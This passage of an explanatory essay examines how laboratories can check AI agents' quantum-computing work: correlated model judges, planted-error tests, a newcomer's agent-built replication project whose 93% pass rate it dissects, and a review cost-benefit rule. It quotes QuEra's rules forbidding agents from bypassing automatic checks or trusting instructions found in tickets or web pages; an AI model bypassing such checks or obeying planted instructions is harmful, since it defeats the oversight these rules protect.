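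Models may be especially useful for reading code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of published papers, and several commented that the AI reviewers had checked the code more thoroughly. These are individual comments rather than a measured rate, but they fit the ORBIT-Q results, in which GPT-5.5 and simple automatic rules made most of the rejections.

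It is harder to tell whether a model reviewer is right. In Q-DevBench, GPT-5.2 graded 1,850 runs. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regrade 207 of them, chosen to cover every configuration, task type and score level. They report substantial to almost perfect agreement, and the configurations at the top and bottom of the ranking stayed there.

That shows that the grades don't depend much on which of these two models applies the marking scheme. The grades could still be wrong, because both judges worked from the same summary of each run, produced by another step of the software. If the summaries missed a bad fit in ten of a hundred runs, both judges could give those ten runs full marks and agree perfectly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't audit the summaries separately and that a broad comparison with human graders remains to be done.

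Models can also make the same mistakes without sharing a summary. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with nine model judges on 1,000 items whose correct answers were known. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, although independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. Of the 341 items where the judges were either all right or all wrong, they were wrong on 15%.

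A high agreement rate may also mean little when most of the work is acceptable. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers for each. For 31 of the analyses, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. An AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 (70%), fewer than the 31 it would have matched by approving every analysis. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, so the majority view is itself an uncertain standard.

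A laboratory can learn more by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. Barnes recommends a similar check for automated tests, in which the programmer deliberately breaks the program, for instance by changing a "<" to a ">", and confirms that a test fails. In code for a quantum processor, the laboratory could swap two digits, omit a factor of 2π or replace the observable with the density. An expert would need to choose the errors, but the laboratory could reuse them with every new model.

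### Who should judge the result?

Some companies expect experts to do much less of this work. In *The autonomous quantum lab*, Conductor Quantum, a San Francisco company, describes an agent that trapped and detected electrons on a chip made by EeroQ after a single request in plain English, without a researcher intervening. The company envisions laboratories where agents design experiments, interpret the data and decide what to do next. It sells software for such laboratories and reports no error rate for the demonstration.

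Its best argument is that somebody can calibrate a small device by hand in an afternoon, but there isn't enough time to calibrate 1,000 qubits that way. That is a good reason to automate calibration but a weak reason to automate interpretation, because laboratories don't announce discoveries such as new phases of matter in such large numbers. Even for calibration, Conductor Quantum recommends starting with fixed routines and adding an agent to diagnose their failures.

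*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that, in its instructions to agents, the company StrongDM forbids human review of code. Other developers want people to remain accountable at every step.

Many researchers who have tested agents in laboratories want experts to keep interpreting the results. Cai and colleagues support using agents to take measurements while people oversee the interpretation. Barnes writes that interpretation can't be fully outsourced "for now at least". Quantonation, despite its financial interest, says that agents don't remove the need for judgement and recommends verification at every important step.

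These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the companies mostly describe what they expect, while the researchers describe what they have seen. They still disagree about whether an agent will be able to notice when it has misinterpreted something. A successful demonstration can't settle this, because it includes no misinterpretation for the agent to notice.

### How one project reached 93%

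In the self-published Quantum Inspire project, a newcomer vibe-coded more than 100 quantum experiments without an expert, at one point asking the agent what a Hamiltonian was. The project's home page, TU Delft's *How might AI accelerate quantum?*, reports that agents replicated six landmark papers on real hardware and that 93% of the 27 claims tested passed. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, wrote the circuits and the analysis.

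The project's own pages give inconsistent counts of how many claims passed. *Tier 1 Complete + Kim 2023* gives a total of 25 out of 27, but the rows of its table add up to 26 out of 28. The dashboard, *Testing Published Quantum Results*, reports 23 out of 24 across seven papers, and lists the 2014 paper by Peruzzo and others as 6 out of 8 in one place and 3 out of 3 in another. The overall pass rate hardly changes, but evidently nobody settled the list of claims before testing them.

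A bigger problem is that a claim can pass without working on real hardware. The project tested a nine-qubit version of the 127-qubit experiment that Kim and others ran in 2023. All three claims passed on the emulator, but the dashboard marks the results on both real processors as partial. For the Peruzzo paper, it marks the results on IBM's processor as a failure. An earlier post, *We Tried to Replicate 4 Quantum Computing Papers. Here's What Happened*, separates the results by machine.

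| Machine | Claims tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator | 13 | 12 |
| IBM Torino | 7 | 3 |
| Tuna-9 (Delft) | 5 | 3 |
| IQM Garnet | 5 | 5 |

On the three real processors together, 11 of 17 tests passed, or 65%.

Some claims were also easy to satisfy, such as that an optimisation algorithm does better than random guessing, or that a signal shrinks as noise builds up. The emulator for the second test simulated noise, so a shrinking signal was unsurprising.

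Several tests that first failed later passed. On IBM's processor, the calculated energy of a hydrogen molecule was wrong by 9.2 kilocalories per mole. The error fell to 0.22 after the agent switched on TREX, which corrects errors in reading out the qubits. TREX is a legitimate method, and one of the original papers relied on a correction of its own. But the author tried several corrections and could compare each result with the exact energy. Adding two more corrections to TREX raised the error to 10.0, and a different method gave an error of 12.84. If nobody had known the molecule's exact energy, the author couldn't have chosen the best correction this way.

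The write-up also contains a mistake that a conclusion review should find. The claim was that symmetry verification, which discards results that break a known rule, reduces the error at least twofold. The write-up attributes a 119-fold improvement on IBM's processor to symmetry verification, but that improvement came from TREX. Symmetry verification gave a 3.6-fold improvement on Tuna-9, so the claim may still be true.

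The 93% is therefore the share of claims that eventually passed on at least one machine, often in a smaller version and after debugging. It doesn't measure how likely the agent's code was to be right, or how often a newcomer could believe a new result.

The project does show that a persistent newcomer can find some silent errors. According to Quantum Vibecoding, about 80 of the 349 substantive prompts were critical questions. When the author asked the agent to act as a sceptical reviewer, it found an error in how the project's own maths library implemented a basic two-qubit gate. When an error-detection experiment worked at the first attempt, the author asked whether the result was real, which led to the discovery that a missing preparation step had made one of the checks random. Anyone can ask such questions, but the project doesn't show how many errors they missed.

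### QuEra's written rules

QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* (2026) describes the company's written rules for AI agents, including when they need an expert. The company keeps these rules in the same folders as its control code. A general file lists which code is sensitive, who owns it, what requires human approval and which commands test a change. Folders closer to the hardware have stricter rules, which an agent working there receives automatically.

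The two main principles are evidence and restraint. Evidence means that an agent proposing a change must report which tests it ran, which passed or failed, and what it left unchecked. It must also identify which lines it wrote and which a person wrote. Restraint means that the agent must not bypass the automatic checks or put a change directly into a protected version of the code. It also must not trust an instruction just because it arrived in a ticket or on a web page.

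Listing what went unchecked is particularly useful because omissions are hard to spot, as Litvak's seven missed errors show. But the agent can list only the omissions it is aware of. In the labelling bug, it wouldn't have listed the order of the digits unless it had realised that the order could be wrong.

The rules themselves needed review. QuEra's engineers found that the first version gave wrong locations for some data formats and referred to a file that existed on only one machine. The company hasn't published figures on how many errors the rules prevent. The rules deal mainly with software changes, so an agent could follow all of them and still draw the wrong conclusion from a measurement.

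### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help to decide whether to review a particular piece of work. Let p be the chance that an error remains after the automatic checks, s the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, C the cost of an error that nobody catches and R the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected cost is pC. With one, it is R + p(1 − s)C. The review is worth doing when it lowers the total, which means when

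$$p \times s \times C > R$$

The quantities the rule compares must be in the same unit, and hours of work are convenient. R should include the time spent on false alarms. All the inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works.

| Case | p | s | C | R | p × s × C | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recalibration | 0.02 | 0.7 | 40 hours | 2 hours | 0.56 hours | No |
| New physics claim | 0.10 | 0.7 | 40 hours | 2 hours | 2.8 hours | Yes |
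| New claim, weaker reviewer | 0.10 | 0.3 | 40 hours | 2 hours | 1.2 hours | No |
| New claim that others build on, weaker reviewer | 0.10 | 0.3 | 400 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours | Yes |

With the inputs in the first two rows, a review saves more time than it takes, on average, once p exceeds 2/(0.7 × 40), or about 7%. At p = 0.02, reviewing the recalibration would save time only if a mistake wasted more than 143 hours, which is unlikely if the next benchmark measurement would reveal it. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 7%, a laboratory would need 41 consecutive runs without an error and a check that detects every error.

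If the laboratory uses the saved program for 100 recalibrations, a two-hour review of it adds 1.2 minutes per run, compared with an expected saving of up to 34 minutes. An expert should therefore review the procedure and its acceptance limits once, and again after any change, but needn't look at each routine run.

For the new physics claim, 10% may be too low. The best system in QIQCBench gave a wrong answer in up to 22% of its attempts, and using 22% would raise the expected saving to 6.2 hours. C is also likely to be much larger than 40 hours if the laboratory publishes the result, because C should include the time other people lose by relying on that result.

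The third row matters because its share of 0.3 is close to the share of inserted errors that peer reviewers caught. A reviewer who can't judge the code at all catches almost no errors, so s is about zero and the review is never worth doing. It may also do harm by making others think somebody has checked the work.

A model's review takes so little time that it is nearly always worth doing. If it takes six minutes of someone's time and catches half the errors, it saves more time than it takes, on average, whenever p is above 0.5%. It is less clear whether it can replace the expert's review. Suppose that p is 10% and the model finds nothing wrong. If the model catches half of such errors, the remaining chance of one is about 5%, and the expert's review would take two hours but save only 1.5 on average. If the model catches only a fifth, the remaining chance is about 8%, and the expert's review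 would save 2.3 hours on average, which makes it worth doing. This calculation assumes that the expert still catches 70% of the errors the model missed, which may be too optimistic if those errors are harder to find.

The decision can therefore depend on s, which few laboratories have measured. Planting errors gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for s runs from 48% to 85%. In the example of the new claim, review falls just short of being worthwhile at 48% but is clearly worthwhile at 85%.

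The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when a mistake could destroy a unique sample or hurt someone. Limits in the driver and physical interlocks protect better in those cases because they don't depend on a reviewer noticing the error.
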